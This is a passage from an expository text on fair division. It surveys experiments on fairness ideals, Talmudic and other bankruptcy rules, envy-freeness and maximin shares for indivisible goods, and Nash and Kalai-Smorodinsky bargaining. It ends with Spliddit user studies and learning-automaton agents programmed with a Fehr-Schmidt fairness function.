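Participants who divided money between themselves and their partner were less fair. In the first version, their letters entitled them to 52 per cent on average, and they took 64 per cent. In the second, they were entitled to half and took 59 per cent. Konow then had the dictators from the second version divide another pair's money. One member of this pair had the higher rate, as the dictators themselves did, and the dictators gave that person 56 per cent on average.

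Konow argues that people who had taken more than their share convinced themselves that a higher rate justified it. One wrote, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason." He estimates that such self-deception accounts for 57 per cent of the unfairness among the unfair dictators whose choices fit his model. But the dictators had just justified their first decision in writing, so some may only have wanted to look consistent.

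The experiment did not address the harder question of whether people control how fast they work. The number of letters someone finishes in five minutes depends on dexterity as well as effort. Konow's general theory allows such differences to be removed from a person's input, but his dividers had no information about them and apparently counted every letter. If Joel works twice as fast as Mara because of natural talent, the accountability principle seems to favour counting hours, but if he is faster because he spent years practising, it favours counting finished pieces.

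### Three ideals in one experiment

Konow examined how far a single principle could explain people's views of fairness. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, instead assumed that people hold different principles and estimated how many hold each. Suppose A invests 100 kroner at a return of 3 and B invests 200 at a return of 2. A produces 300 kroner and B produces 400, so they have 700 to divide:

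| Ideal | Basis of division | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 350 | 350 |
| Libertarian | What each produced | 300 | 400 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Share of the investment | 233 | 467 |

The liberal egalitarian ideal applies the accountability principle to investments. A chose to invest a third of the money, so A gets a third of the total. A's higher return was luck, so it doesn't increase A's share.

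The participants were 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each started with 300 kroner, then worth about 50 dollars, and was randomly assigned a rate of return of 2 or 4. They played two games with different partners and could invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each. After learning what the partner had invested and produced, each player proposed a division of the total.

Selfishness makes it hard to tell which ideal a player holds. On average the players offered 27 per cent of the total, and 31 per cent of the offers left the partner with nothing. The average offer cannot reveal the ideals either. Under any of the three, the fair offers of the two players in a pair add up to the whole sum and therefore average half of it. Cappelen and colleagues instead fitted a utility function to the individual offers:

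V = γy − β(y − m)² / (2X)

Here y is the amount a player keeps, m is the amount the player considers fair, and X is the total. The weights γ and β measure how much the player cares about money and about fairness. This β is not the one in the Fehr-Schmidt function. The player's best choice is y = m + γX/β, which is the fair amount plus some fraction of the total.

At the estimated weights, this fraction is about 13 per cent for the median player. If A is the median player, A keeps 441 kroner as a strict egalitarian, 391 as a libertarian and 324 as a liberal egalitarian. A libertarian who cares less about fairness might also keep 441, so the researchers could not identify a player's ideal from one offer and had to look at how offers changed between situations. When only the investments differ, libertarians and liberal egalitarians agree on an unequal split, while strict egalitarians divide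 equally. When only the returns differ, only libertarians consider an unequal split fair.

The best-fitting shares were 43.5 per cent strict egalitarians, 38.1 per cent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 per cent libertarians. With so few participants, the true share of strict egalitarians could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 61 per cent, so the experiment does not establish which ideal was the most common. It provides better evidence that all three were present, since leaving out any of them made the model fit much worse. It also gives a reason to doubt that inequity aversion fully explains fairness, because more than half of the players seem to have taken the investments into account.

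The experiment's design may have raised the number of strict egalitarians. Of the 96 students, 85 invested all their money. About half of these put 200 kroner in the first game and 100 in the second, and the rest did the opposite. A player who saw a partner invest only 100 could guess that the partner had put 200 into the other game, and might then have thought the low investment too arbitrary to justify a smaller share.

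Cappelen and colleagues also checked whether players adopted the ideal that paid them best. Where the ideals disagreed, doing so would have justified an average share of 59 per cent for themselves instead of 50. Players asked for 73 per cent in those situations and 71 per cent when all three ideals required an equal split, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result does not contradict Konow's evidence of self-deception, because all his dictators in the second version had the higher rate and he could also observe how they divided other people's money.

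### Norwegians and Americans as outside judges

Asking people who have no money at stake is a more direct way to observe fairness ideals. For *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) recruited 1,000 members of the public in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. Each participant decided how to pay two online workers who had done the same assignment. One worker initially had 6 dollars and the other nothing, and the participant could move any amount between them.

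Some judges faced a version in which luck had determined who got the 6 dollars, and others faced one in which the more productive worker had received it. In a third version, luck had again decided, but moving money between the workers had a cost. Egalitarians would equalise the payments whether luck or productivity had caused the difference, libertarians would leave the payments alone in both cases, and meritocrats would equalise them only when luck had caused the difference.

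The proportion of meritocrats was similar in the two countries, at an estimated 37.5 per cent of Americans and 42.5 per cent of Norwegians. The United States had more libertarians and Norway more egalitarians. Meritocrats differ slightly from liberal egalitarians, because productivity may depend on talent as well as choice. In both countries, judges accepted far more inequality when it came from productivity than from luck. The cost of moving money made almost no difference.

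Inequality between the workers, measured by the Gini coefficient (zero when incomes are equal), averaged 0.43 after the Americans' decisions and 0.24 after the Norwegians'. Almås and colleagues point out that this gap is strikingly similar to the gap in actual income inequality between the two countries. The resemblance is probably partly accidental, because the averages depend on how many judges faced each version of the task. The comparison between countries is more reliable, because Americans and Norwegians faced the same choices with the same information. Judges with no stake in the outcome therefore still disagreed about which inputs should count.

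### Claims that exceed the estate

A debt already has an amount in money, so creditors do not have to choose a unit for their inputs. They can still disagree about how to share a shortfall. Suppose a man dies owing 100, 200 and 300 and leaves an estate of 200. Each debt is a claim, an amount to which the creditor has a recognised title. There are at least four ways to divide the estate:

1. Under the proportional rule, the estate covers a third of the debts, so each creditor receives a third of their claim: 33.3, 66.7 and 100.
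2. Under equal awards, everyone receives the same amount unless it exceeds their claim. Here each receives 66.7.
3. Under equal losses, the creditors share the shortfall of 400. An equal loss of 133.3 would exceed the smallest claim, so that creditor loses 100 and receives nothing. The others lose 150 each and receive 50 and 150.
4. Under the Talmudic rule, the creditors receive 50, 75 and 75.

The last division comes from the Talmud, the body of Jewish law, and it puzzled commentators for about two thousand years. The Talmud also prescribes an equal split of 33.3 each for an estate of 100, and a proportional split of 50, 100 and 150 for an estate of 300. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, found a single rule that produces all three divisions.

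They used another Talmudic case, in which one person claims a whole garment and another claims half. The person who claims half concedes the other half, and the two split the contested half equally, so the first person gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter. The same rule can be applied to the creditors with claims of 100 and 200, who receive 125 between them. The creditor who claims 100 concedes 25 to the other, and they split the remaining 100 equally, which gives them 50 and 75, as in the text. The creditors with claims of 200 and 300 receive 150 together. Each claims all of it, so they get 75 each.

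Aumann and Maschler prove that for any estate and any claims, exactly one division passes this test for every pair of creditors. If the estate is no more than half of the total claims, the creditors share it equally, except that anyone who reaches half of their claim stops receiving money and the others split the rest. If the estate is larger, the same rule divides the shortfall, so no creditor loses more than half of their claim. For example, when the claims are 100, 200 and 300 and the estate is 400, the shortfall is 200. The creditors lose 50, 75 and 75, and so receive 50, 125 and 225.

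Each of the four rules is the only one with a certain property, provided that nobody gets less than nothing or more than their claim:

| Rule | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 | Property found only in this rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | Equal claims get equal awards, and splitting or pooling claims changes nobody's total |
| Equal awards | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | No creditor gets less than another unless paid in full |
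| Equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 | No creditor loses less than another unless left with nothing |
| Talmudic | 50 | 75 | 75 | Every pair divides its joint award as in the garment case |

The property of the proportional rule, that splitting and pooling claims never change anybody's total, is the least obvious. Under any rule with this property, all the creditors except one can pool their claims, and both the pool and the remaining claim can be split into one-dollar claims, without changing the remaining creditor's total. Equal claims get equal awards, so each of the 600 one-dollar claims must get a third of a dollar. The remaining creditor must therefore have had a third of their claim to begin with, and the same argument applies to every creditor.

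The other rules can reward creditors for splitting or combining their claims on paper. Suppose the largest creditor divides the claim of 300 among three relatives. Under the proportional rule, the family still receives 100. Under equal awards or the Talmudic rule, each of the five claimants now receives 40, so the family collects 120 instead of 66.7 or 75, respectively. Under equal losses, each claimant loses 80, and the family receives 60 instead of 150. Large creditors would therefore want to split their claims under some rules, and small creditors would want to pool theirs under others. This is a good argument for the proportional rule where debts are easy to transfer.

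Treating every dollar of debt equally can also seem irrelevant. Aumann and Maschler observe that if the estate is no larger than the smallest debt, one could reasonably ignore any part of a claim that exceeds the estate, which makes all the claims equal. They also suggest that a creditor who recovers less than half of a debt tends to write it off and focus on the amount received, while one who recovers more than half focuses on the loss. This would explain why the Talmudic rule changes at the halfway point, but they base this explanation on legal principles in the Talmud, not on observations of creditors.

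In the garment case, at least one claim must be wrong because two people cannot both own the whole garment, whereas in bankruptcy all the creditors' claims are valid. Aumann and Maschler acknowledge this difference but see no clear reason why it should stop creditors from dividing the contested amount equally. Still, the idea of conceding something is more natural when the parties dispute who owns it. The uniqueness proof shows what follows from the garment principle, but not that creditors should accept it.

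### The same numbers as needs and as tastes

None of these rules takes account of what the money will do for the people who receive it. *On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) studied how people divide goods when recipients benefit from them differently. Respondents, mostly applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, had to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. Both care only about the vitamin, and they cannot trade afterwards.

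In this version, 82 per cent of respondents gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith the other 4 and all the avocados, giving each 800 milligrams. Only 2 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, although this produces the largest total, 1,800 milligrams compared with 1,600. This division is also envy-free, meaning that neither would prefer the other's fruit.

Other respondents read that Jones likes grapefruit and will pay up to a dollar a pound for it but detests avocados, while Smith likes both equally and will pay up to 50 cents. The numbers are the same, but they now describe tastes. Further versions lowered Smith's number from 50 to 20:

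| Description | Smith's number | Equal benefit to both | Largest total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 50 | 82% | 2% |
| Tastes | 50 | 28% | 35% |
| Needs | 20 | 82% | 3% |
| Tastes | 20 | 6% | 47% |

Most respondents gave Smith extra fruit to compensate when his body absorbed less of the vitamin, but hardly any did when he merely enjoyed the fruit less. According to Bar-Hillel's summary of this research, people give more to the less efficient recipient when dividing by need and to the more efficient one when dividing by pleasure. But the willingness to compensate for need had a limit. When Smith absorbed only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, equalising the benefit would have left Jones with 2 grapefruit, and only 38 per cent of respondents chose that division.

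Yaari and Bar-Hillel compared these answers with nine formal rules, including maximising the total benefit, helping the worst-off person and several models of bargaining. Each rule gave the same division for needs as for tastes, because it used only the fruit and the two sets of numbers. Labelling the benefits as needs or tastes would fix the problem in these examples, but not in general. In another version with the same possible combinations of benefit, Jones needed some avocado to absorb the vitamin in grapefruit, while Smith needed a different vitamin found only in avocados. Both still had medical needs, but the proportion who chose equal benefit fell from 82 to 37 per cent.

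The respondents answered a hypothetical question at the end of an entrance examination, and some may have treated it as a puzzle with a correct answer. This could have made equal benefit more popular, but it would have affected both descriptions. A more serious problem is that the two descriptions measured benefit in different units. Two people who each get 800 milligrams of a vitamin get the same amount, but two people who would each pay 8 dollars for their fruit may not enjoy it equally. Some of the difference between the results for needs and tastes could therefore come from doubts about whether equal prices mean equal enjoyment.

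### Which input counts and who measures it

It is often unclear whether something is a need or a taste. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, which could be called a need, a taste or a condition of being productive. Beliefs add a further complication. When Jones and Smith differed only in how much vitamin they believed the fruit contained, 51 per cent of respondents equalised the amounts each thought he was getting, and 34 per cent halved both kinds of fruit. Yet if both would pay a cent for each milligram, their different beliefs lead to exactly the same offers as the different tastes did, so someone who saw only the offers could not tell whether the two men differed in belief or in taste.

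The person who supplies the information may also gain by distorting it. Suppose Smith absorbs 50 milligrams from each fruit but reports 20. A divider who wants to equalise benefit then gives him 8 grapefruit instead of 4, and he gets 1,000 milligrams instead of 800. If the divider wants the largest total, Smith has an incentive to exaggerate his benefit instead. Yaari and Bar-Hillel avoided this problem by assuming that the recipients feel a duty to tell the truth, and in the version about needs the numbers came from doctors. Institutions that score applicants' needs cannot assume that applicants will be honest.

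Uncertainty about an input can change the division even when nobody lies. In *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behavior*, Cappelen, Möllerström and colleagues (2022) found that when people could not be sure whether an inequality came from performance or luck, most of those with a meritocratic view moved strongly towards an equal split. Someone who divides equally may therefore think that contribution should count but doubt the record of who contributed what. Unlike a strict egalitarian, that person might choose an unequal split if the record were more reliable.

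An outside measurer can make a record such as a timesheet more reliable, but the manager must still decide whether to reward hours, finished pieces or need. Announcing the measure in advance stops the manager from choosing it later to favour a particular worker. It also changes how people work, because a bonus in proportion to hours gives Joel a reason to slow down.

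## Dividing goods that people value differently

Rules for sharing a debt or a bonus treat every dollar alike, whoever receives it, but many divisions involve objects that people value differently. Suppose Ann and Ben inherit a car, a piano and a clock. An appraiser could put a market price on each item, but if Ben plays the piano every day and Ann would never touch it, the price is a poor guide to what it is worth to either of them. It is also hard to tell which of them would enjoy the car more, because nobody can measure both people's enjoyment in the same unit. Economists and mathematicians have therefore looked for standards of fairness that each person can check using only their own valuations.

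### Divide-and-choose

Two people can share a cake fairly without a common measure of value if one cuts and the other chooses. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Out of 100 points, Ann gives the chocolate 80 and the vanilla 20, and Ben does the reverse.

1. Ann cuts the cake into two pieces that are worth 50 points each to her. One piece has five eighths of the chocolate, and the other has the rest of the chocolate and all the vanilla.
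2. Ben values these pieces at 12.5 and 87.5 points, so he takes the one with the vanilla.
3. Ann gets the remaining piece, which is worth 50 to her.

Ann and Ben are each sure of at least half the cake by their own valuation. Ann made the pieces equal by hers, and at least one piece must be worth 50 or more to Ben because the two add up to 100. The fair-share guarantee is that each of n people gets at least one nth of the total by their own valuation. The technical literature calls this proportionality, but it is different from the proportional rule for claims, which needs amounts that everyone accepts.

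The chooser does better than the cutter here, but a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can reverse that. If Ann puts all the chocolate and a third of the vanilla in one piece, Ben still prefers the other (53 points against 47), and Ann ends up with 87. But if she has misjudged him and he takes the piece with the chocolate, she is left with 13, because the guarantee holds only when the cutter makes two pieces she values equally.

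### Items that nobody can cut

Some goods, such as a piano, are useless if divided. Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022) note in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* that exact standards of fairness are hard to meet with such goods, and that much recent research studies weaker versions of them. The table below gives five standards. In the formulas, vᵢ(S) is the value person i places on a bundle S, and it equals the sum of the values person i places on the items in S. Aᵢ is the bundle person i receives, and M is the whole set of items.

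| Standard | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | Nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for all i and j |
| Fair-share guarantee | Everyone gets at least one nth of the total by their own valuation | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for all i |
| Envy-freeness up to one good | Any envy disappears if we ignore some one item in the other person's bundle | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g) for some item g in Aⱼ |
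| Maximin share | Everyone gets at least what they could secure by sorting the items into n bundles and taking the worst | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ the largest possible value of min[vᵢ(T₁), …, vᵢ(Tₙ)] over all ways of sorting M into T₁, …, Tₙ |
| Maximum Nash product | No other division has a larger product of everyone's values | v₁(A₁) × … × vₙ(Aₙ) is as large as possible |

An envy-free division that hands out every item also gives everyone a fair share, because a bundle that is at least as good as each of the others is at least as good as the average. The reverse is true for two people but can fail for three. For example, someone who values their own bundle at 40 and the others at 60 and 0 has more than a third of the total but still envies one person.

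Suppose Ann values the car at 70, the piano at 20 and the clock at 10, while Ben values them at 60, 30 and 10. Whoever goes without the car envies the other. Even with both of the other items, Ann would have 30 and see 70 in Ben's hands, and Ben would have 40 and see 60 in Ann's. So no complete division is envy-free, and none gives both of them their fair share of 50. Throwing items away does not help unless they throw away all three. These are the divisions in which each of them gets something:

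| Ann gets | Ben gets | Ann's value | Ben's value | Product | Envy-free up to one good | Both get their maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Piano, clock | 70 | 40 | 2,800 | Yes | Yes |
| Car, clock | Piano | 80 | 30 | 2,400 | Yes | No |
| Piano, clock | Car | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | Yes | Yes |
| Piano | Car, clock | 20 | 70 | 1,400 | Yes | No |
| Car, piano | Clock | 90 | 10 | 900 | No | No |
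| Clock | Car, piano | 10 | 90 | 900 | No | No |

Giving Ann the car and Ben the other two items meets both of the weaker standards. Ben envies Ann, but removing the car would leave her with nothing and end his envy. A person's maximin share is the most they can guarantee themselves if they sort the items into two bundles and receive the worse one. Ann and Ben each do best by putting the car alone in one bundle, which guarantees Ann 30 and Ben 40. The division gives Ann 70 and Ben 40, so both get at least their maximin share.

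Giving Ben the car and Ann the rest also meets both standards, so they do not determine who gets the car. Maximising the product does, since 2,800 is more than 1,800. The result also does not depend on the units each person uses. If Ben scored the items out of 1,000 instead of 100, every product would be ten times larger and their order would stay the same. A rule that maximised the sum of the two values would give Ben everything after that change.

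In 2016, Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved that a division with the largest product is always envy-free up to one good, provided that some division gives everyone something they value. Suppose Ben would still envy Ann no matter which single item was removed from her bundle. At least one item that Ben values in her bundle makes up a fraction f of the bundle's value to him and at most f of its value to her. Moving that item to Ben multiplies Ann's value by at least 1 − f. Ben valued his own bundle at less than 1 − f times hers, so the move multiplies his value by more than 1/(1 − f). The product therefore rises, so the original division did not have the largest product.

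Money can remove the envy altogether. If the values are in dollars, Ann can take the car and pay Ben between 10 and 20 dollars. If she pays 15 dollars, each of them values their own share at 55 dollars and the other's at only 45, counting the payment.

### Nash's bargaining solution and its rival

The product comes from John Nash, who in 1950 proposed a solution for two people who can both gain from an agreement but disagree about which one. He required that the solution waste nothing, treat people in identical positions identically, and not depend on the units in which each person's value is expressed. He also required that it stay the same if options that it did not select become unavailable. Only one rule satisfies all four conditions. It picks the agreement that maximises

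(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u is what a person gets from the agreement and d is that person's fallback, meaning what they get if the talks fail.

Nash's theory assumes that people can mix options, for instance by taking turns. Suppose Ann has the car for a fraction t of the year, and Ben has it for the rest and keeps the piano and the clock all year. Ann gets 70t and Ben gets 100 − 60t. If both have a fallback of 0, the product of these two amounts is largest when Ann has the car for ten months, which gives her 58.3 and Ben 50.

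Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the condition about unavailable options in 1975. They compared each person's gain with the largest gain, b − d, that the person could make without pushing the other below the fallback. Their solution is the efficient agreement at which both people get the same fraction of that maximum:

(u₁ − d₁) / (b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (b₂ − d₂)

Ann and Ben could each get at most 100, so this solution gives them 53.8 each. Now suppose that their aunt's will limits Ann to ten months a year with the car and leaves her nothing else. Nash's solution does not change, because it already gave her exactly ten months. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution now gives Ann only 38.9 and Ben 66.7, because the most she could get is much lower. People who think that Ann should not lose out because of a limit she had not exceeded will prefer Nash's solution.

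Other cases favour Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. Suppose Ann and Ben can choose an agreement worth 75 to each of them, or one worth 100 to either person and nothing to the other, and they can also draw lots between these. Both solutions give each person 75. Then a new agreement becomes available that is worth 100 to Ann and 70 to Ben. For any amount that Ann might receive, Ben could now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet Nash's solution selects the new agreement, which leaves Ben 5 points worse off, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each person 76.9.

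Both solutions reward a better fallback. If Ann would get something worth 40 from another relative when the talks failed, while Ben would get nothing, the results for the original three items change as follows:

| | Nash: Ann | Nash: Ben | Kalai-Smorodinsky: Ann | Kalai-Smorodinsky: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 58.3 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Ann's fallback is 40 | 75.0 | 35.0 | 73.4 | 36.6 |

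Ann's tastes and the items are the same in both rows, and she never uses the fallback. She gains because she would lose less by walking away.

Some philosophers and economists deny that a bargaining solution is a theory of fairness. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970 that unemployed workers may accept terrible wages because they would otherwise starve, but that does not make the agreement a good one. In 1955, R. B. Braithwaite had applied a bargaining argument to a pianist and a trumpeter whose playing disturbed each other. He gave the trumpeter 27 evenings for every 16 of the pianist's, because the trumpeter minded less when both played at once. Rawls objected that shares based on the power to threaten are not just.

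David Gauthier, who defended a solution close to Kalai and Smorodinsky's in 1986, tried to address this worry by excluding any advantage that a person gains by making the other worse off. That rules out gains from threats, but a fallback can also depend on luck, such as having a rich relative. The computer scientists' version of the product goes further and sets everyone's fallback at zero. It no longer describes what real bargainers would agree to, so it needs a defence as a rule of fairness, for instance its link with envy-freeness. Like the bargaining models that Yaari and Bar-Hillel compared with people's answers to the fruit problem, it also ignores why people value the items.

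### Envy or unequal payoffs

Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, gave 267 students in Bonn up to ten hypothetical problems much like Ann and Ben's. In one, the first person valued three items at 49, 46 and 5, and the second valued them at 47, 48 and 5. Every division that hands out all three items leaves at least one person envying the other. Seventy per cent of the students gave each person their favourite large item and threw the small one away, which left payoffs of 49 and 48. Another 23 per cent gave the small item to the second person, for payoffs of 49 and 53, which is the division with the largest product of payoffs. Most students therefore gave up some value to avoid either envy or a gap of 4 points.

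Another problem separated the desire for equal payoffs from the desire to remove envy. Most students assigned three items to three people in a way that gave payoffs of 45, 40 and 45, with 5 units of money left to give out. Giving the money to the second person made the payoffs equal. Giving it to the third removed that person's envy, because they valued the first person's item at 50. Of the 223 students who assigned the items this way, 66 per cent equalised the payoffs and only 15 per cent removed the envy.

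Some students chose equality even when it left everyone worse off. In one problem, a third of the students chose payoffs of 45 for each of three people over an envy-free division with payoffs of 48, 60 and 52. But envy-freeness had some influence when payoffs were the same. When two divisions both gave 40, 52 and 52, the envy-free one was more than twice as popular.

In *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) had 204 people bargain over items by computer and paid them according to the values of the items they received. In one round, a pair could agree on an envy-free division with payoffs of 55 and 38, or on a division with payoffs of 46 and 47. The second division left one person envious because that person valued the other's bundle at 60. Of the 23 pairs that reached an agreement, 21 chose the nearly equal payoffs and one chose the envy-free division.

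Over six such rounds, people chose the nearly equal division slightly more often when it was also envy-free. Herreiner and Puppe conclude that envy-freeness is a secondary criterion, which matters when simpler ones don't settle the choice. The experiment probably understates the importance of envy-freeness. The items were only labels for sums of money, so nobody had to go without an object they wanted. Participants could also usually see what each bundle was worth to the other person in the same currency, which Ann and Ben cannot. In ordinary life people often know only their own tastes, which makes envy-freeness much easier to check than equality.

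### Acceptable shares and offers to swap

Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, tested the weaker standards on 150 online participants. Each participant played one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure and judged ten divisions. Some said whether they found their share acceptable. Others could keep it or swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as a judgement that it was fair. (Language models given the same scenarios applied stricter standards than people, as Han, Hosseini and colleagues found in *Fair Like Us?* (2026).)

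When participants saw only their own share, they accepted bundles just below their maximin share much less often than larger ones. Above that level, the amount seemed to matter less. They accepted 85 per cent of bundles that gave them at least a quarter of the total and 78 per cent of those that needed one more item to reach a quarter. The difference was not statistically significant. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the weaker standard, which allows for the one missing item and is called the fair share up to one good, may be the most useful in practice because a division that meets it always exists and is easy to compute.

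That recommendation goes too far. Each version of the survey collected only 60 answers for each kind of division, so it could easily have missed a real difference of this size. The standard is also extremely weak when there are few items. If Ann got the car, the piano and the clock, Ben would have nothing, but the division would still pass because adding the car would take him to 60, which is more than half.

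Participants judged envy-free divisions clearly fairer than those that met only the fair-share guarantee when asked about swapping, but not when asked about acceptability. The result for swaps may reflect self-interest more than fairness, because nobody can gain by swapping in an envy-free division. When participants knew only their own values, they made 85 per cent of the swaps that would have benefited them. When they could also see the other pirates' values, they made 72 per cent of the swaps that would have helped them and hurt the other pirate. Several participants remarked that a share they found acceptable might not be fair to the whole crew, and neither question measured fairness to the crew.

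Information also affects how fair a division seems. *Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (2022) used an earlier experiment with 360 participants to compare envy-freeness up to one good with hiding some items so that people did not notice a reason for envy. Hosseini and colleagues reported that participants were generally more satisfied when the divider withheld information. A divider could therefore raise reported fairness without giving anyone a better share, so satisfaction is weak evidence that a division is fair.

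### A provably fair algorithm and a group discussion

Spliddit, a public website built by the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia and his students, divides rent, chores, goods and credit using algorithms with proven properties. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, had 55 people use it in small groups and then interviewed them. Thirty per cent rated the fairness of their own result at 4 or lower on a scale from 1 to 7, and 36 per cent rated the group's result that low.

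They gave several reasons for calling results unfair:

- Many wanted everyone to get the same quantity or the same monetary value. About two thirds considered an even distribution essential, even if an uneven one matched people's preferences better.
- Some could not express their preferences accurately as numbers. For chores, the website asked how many times they would do one task to avoid doing another once. A person who answered 10 out of strong feeling could skew the result for a group in which others answered 2.
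- The website gave everyone the same number of points to spread over the goods, although some people cared much less than others about the whole set.
- Some would have given up part of their share for a person with a good reason, but they could not see other people's preferences or adjust the result.

Others entered false numbers to get what they wanted, and this did not always work. The same tactic can work against the maximum Nash product. If Ben claims to value the car at 90 and the other items at 5 each, the largest product is 30 × 90 = 2,700, and he gets the car. He gains 20 points by his true values, and Ann drops from 70 to 30. The proof of fairness applies to the numbers people enter, which may not be their real values.

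In a second experiment, Lee and Baykal had 103 people divide and then do chores in a laboratory kitchen, such as mopping the floor and washing dishes. On average, people whose groups used Spliddit rated the fairness of their own assignments at 4.8, and people whose groups talked for up to ten minutes rated theirs at 6.0. Those who had talked also considered the result fairer for the group as a whole. Many had volunteered for a task or seen others volunteer, and took this as a sign that the assignment was fair. About a quarter had compromised for the others.

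The comparison does not show which part of a discussion makes the difference, because talking let people learn one another's preferences, choose their own principle of division and refuse a task, all at once. Discussion may also have suited some people better than others. Participants who described themselves as influential in groups rated the discussed result much fairer for the group than the algorithm's, while those who described themselves as less influential rated the two about the same. In the interviews for the first study, a quarter of the participants valued the website because it spared them an awkward conversation, and some trusted it because a computer has no interests of its own.

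Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, then studied transparency and control separately. According to Hosseini and colleagues' summary, letting people change the algorithm's division made it seem significantly fairer, but explaining the procedure and the outcome did not. An algorithm's division may therefore work better as a proposal that the group can amend than as a final decision, although amending it can remove the properties that the algorithm guaranteed.

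## Programming a fairness function into an agent

A website such as Spliddit computes a division from the numbers people enter. An agent that bargains also has to choose its own demands and decide which offers to refuse. De Jong and colleagues based both decisions on the Fehr-Schmidt function by having the agent try to increase the function's value. They hoped to turn a descriptive model into a prescriptive one.

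### An agent that learns how much to demand

Each of their agents contains a learning automaton, a small program that learns a single number by trial and error. Here the number is the amount the agent demands from a sum of 100. The demand can be any amount, so the automaton keeps a bell curve of possible demands and gradually shifts and narrows it. Each round has four steps:

1. The automaton tries two demands, the mean of the curve and a random draw from it.
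2. The rules of the game turn each demand into payoffs for all the agents.
3. The Fehr-Schmidt function turns the payoffs into utilities, with an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 0.3 for every agent. If an agent's utility is below zero, it refuses and everyone gets nothing.
4. The automaton moves the mean towards the demand that gave more utility.

Suppose a proposer in a two-player ultimatum game over 100 units makes demands with a mean of 60, and it draws a demand of 62. Its utility is 62 − 0.3 × 24 = 54.8, compared with 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 54 for a demand of 60, so the mean rises. The mean can rise to 72.7, because a responder with an alpha of 0.6 rejects any offer below 27.3. A demand of 72 gives the proposer a utility of 58.8, while a demand of 73 is rejected and gives it nothing.

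Because of this sudden drop, the difference in utility between a demand just below the limit and one just above it could move the mean as far as minus one million. De Jong and colleagues therefore capped the size of each step. When both demands failed, both utilities were zero and there was no basis for choosing a direction, so the researchers programmed the automaton to treat the lower demand as the better one. Some of the agents' moderation in the harder games thus came from the designers' knowledge of the game rather than from the fairness function.

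Across 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, the proposer in the two-player ultimatum game kept 72.3 per cent on average. It kept everything when the responder could not refuse, and half when beta was 0.7. Fehr and Schmidt's algebra predicts all three results, so the experiment shows that the automaton can find the maximum of the function. No people took part, and the proposer's offer of about 28 per cent is well below the human average of 40 per cent.

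### More than two players

De Jong and colleagues extended the ultimatum game to n agents. All but the last take a portion one after another, the last gets what remains, and any of them can refuse the whole division. If the sum is R and the worst-off agent gets x, the others are ahead of it by a total of R − nx. Its utility is

x − [α / (n − 1)] × (R − nx)

which is at least zero when

x ≥ αR / (αn + n − 1)

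With three agents, an alpha of 0.6 and a sum of 100, the worst-off agent needs at least 60/3.8 ≈ 15.8 to accept. If alpha is larger than beta, the others accept whenever it does.

The second game was the Nash bargaining game, in which the agents state their demands at once and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the sum being divided. Agents could again refuse a division that gave them a negative utility, so the same threshold applies.

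| Agents | Lowest acceptable amount | Average result, ultimatum game | Average result, Nash bargaining game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.3 | 72.3 and 27.7 | 48.2 each |
| 3 | 15.8 | 41, 41 and 18 | About 33 each |
| 4 | 11.1 | 29, 29, 29 and 13 | 24.5 each |
| 10 | 4.0 | About 10.5 each, 6.7 for the last | 9.8 each |
| 100 | 0.4 | About 1 each, 2.2 for the last | About 1 each |

The first two of three agents ended up with 41 each, although the threshold formula would have let the first keep 68.4 and leave 15.8 to each of the others. Both had started from an equal split and raised their demands together until the third agent would refuse anything less. De Jong and colleagues consider this result humanlike, since few people exploit others fully. But either agent would have gained utility by taking more from the other, so the equality came from the way they learned, not from the threshold. When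 the agents started from random acceptable divisions, the first two still got similar amounts on average, but individual runs varied more.

The near-equal results in the Nash bargaining game are also hard to attribute to the fairness function. Three agents with no right to refuse still got about 33 each, although 7 per cent of the runs failed to maintain an agreement. De Jong and colleagues did not report a run with purely selfish automata, which would have shown how much the function contributed.

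As the group grows, the threshold falls even relative to an equal share, from 55 per cent of it with two agents to 38 per cent with a hundred, because the function averages the gaps over the other members. Simulations cannot show whether people also become more tolerant in larger groups.

### Partners who do not share the function

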